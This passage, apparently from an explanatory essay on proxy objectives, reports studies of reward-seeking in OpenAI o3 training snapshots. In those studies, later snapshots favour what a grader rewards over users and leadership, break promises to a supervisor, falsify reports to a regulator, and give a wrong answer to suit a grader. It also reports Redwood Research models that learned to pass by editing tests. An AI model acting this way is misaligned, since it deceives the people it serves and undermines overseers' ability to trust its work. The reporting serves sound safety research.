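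Højmark and his colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this test to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different stages of a training run that aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later snapshots sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the results changed much less over the run, so the later snapshots hadn't simply become better at absorbing documents.

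They also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish its work without the tool. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

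In the second condition, the late snapshot kept its promise 91% of the time. An honest person would keep a promise without needing to know who was grading, but the late snapshot's conduct depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a case in which a user asked a late snapshot for a random odd number. Stray data in the request revealed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the snapshot answered 4. The example was chosen because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such answers are.

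Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Another organisation, Redwood Research, had rewarded two models for passing programming tests, and both learned to pass by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original version of the first model to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat, and from 2 to 15 for the second model.

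The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. The snapshots also lacked the safety training that a company would normally add before releasing a model. But safety training may not remove the problem, because if graders reward honest answers, a model can do well by learning what they reward without coming to value honesty itself.

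### The goal behind the proxy

The proofs about proxies all assume that a true objective exists, so none of this counts against there being one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start by giving the person a utility function, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang define error as the gap between a measure and the goal. Rosa's week also has a true objective, √*d* + √*k*, which she would maximise by spending five hours on each kind of activity.

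But someone who doubts that there is a complete true objective can still explain what went wrong. We can say that ten hours of shifts is a worse week than five hours of shifts and five of kindness without ranking every week Rosa might have had.

The case against proxies is also a case against pursuing them *too hard*. Rosa's first three extra hours of counted deeds improved her week, and the charity's top 100 volunteers were far more generous than a random hundred. Both would have done well to stop there, but neither could have known that from the app or the records.
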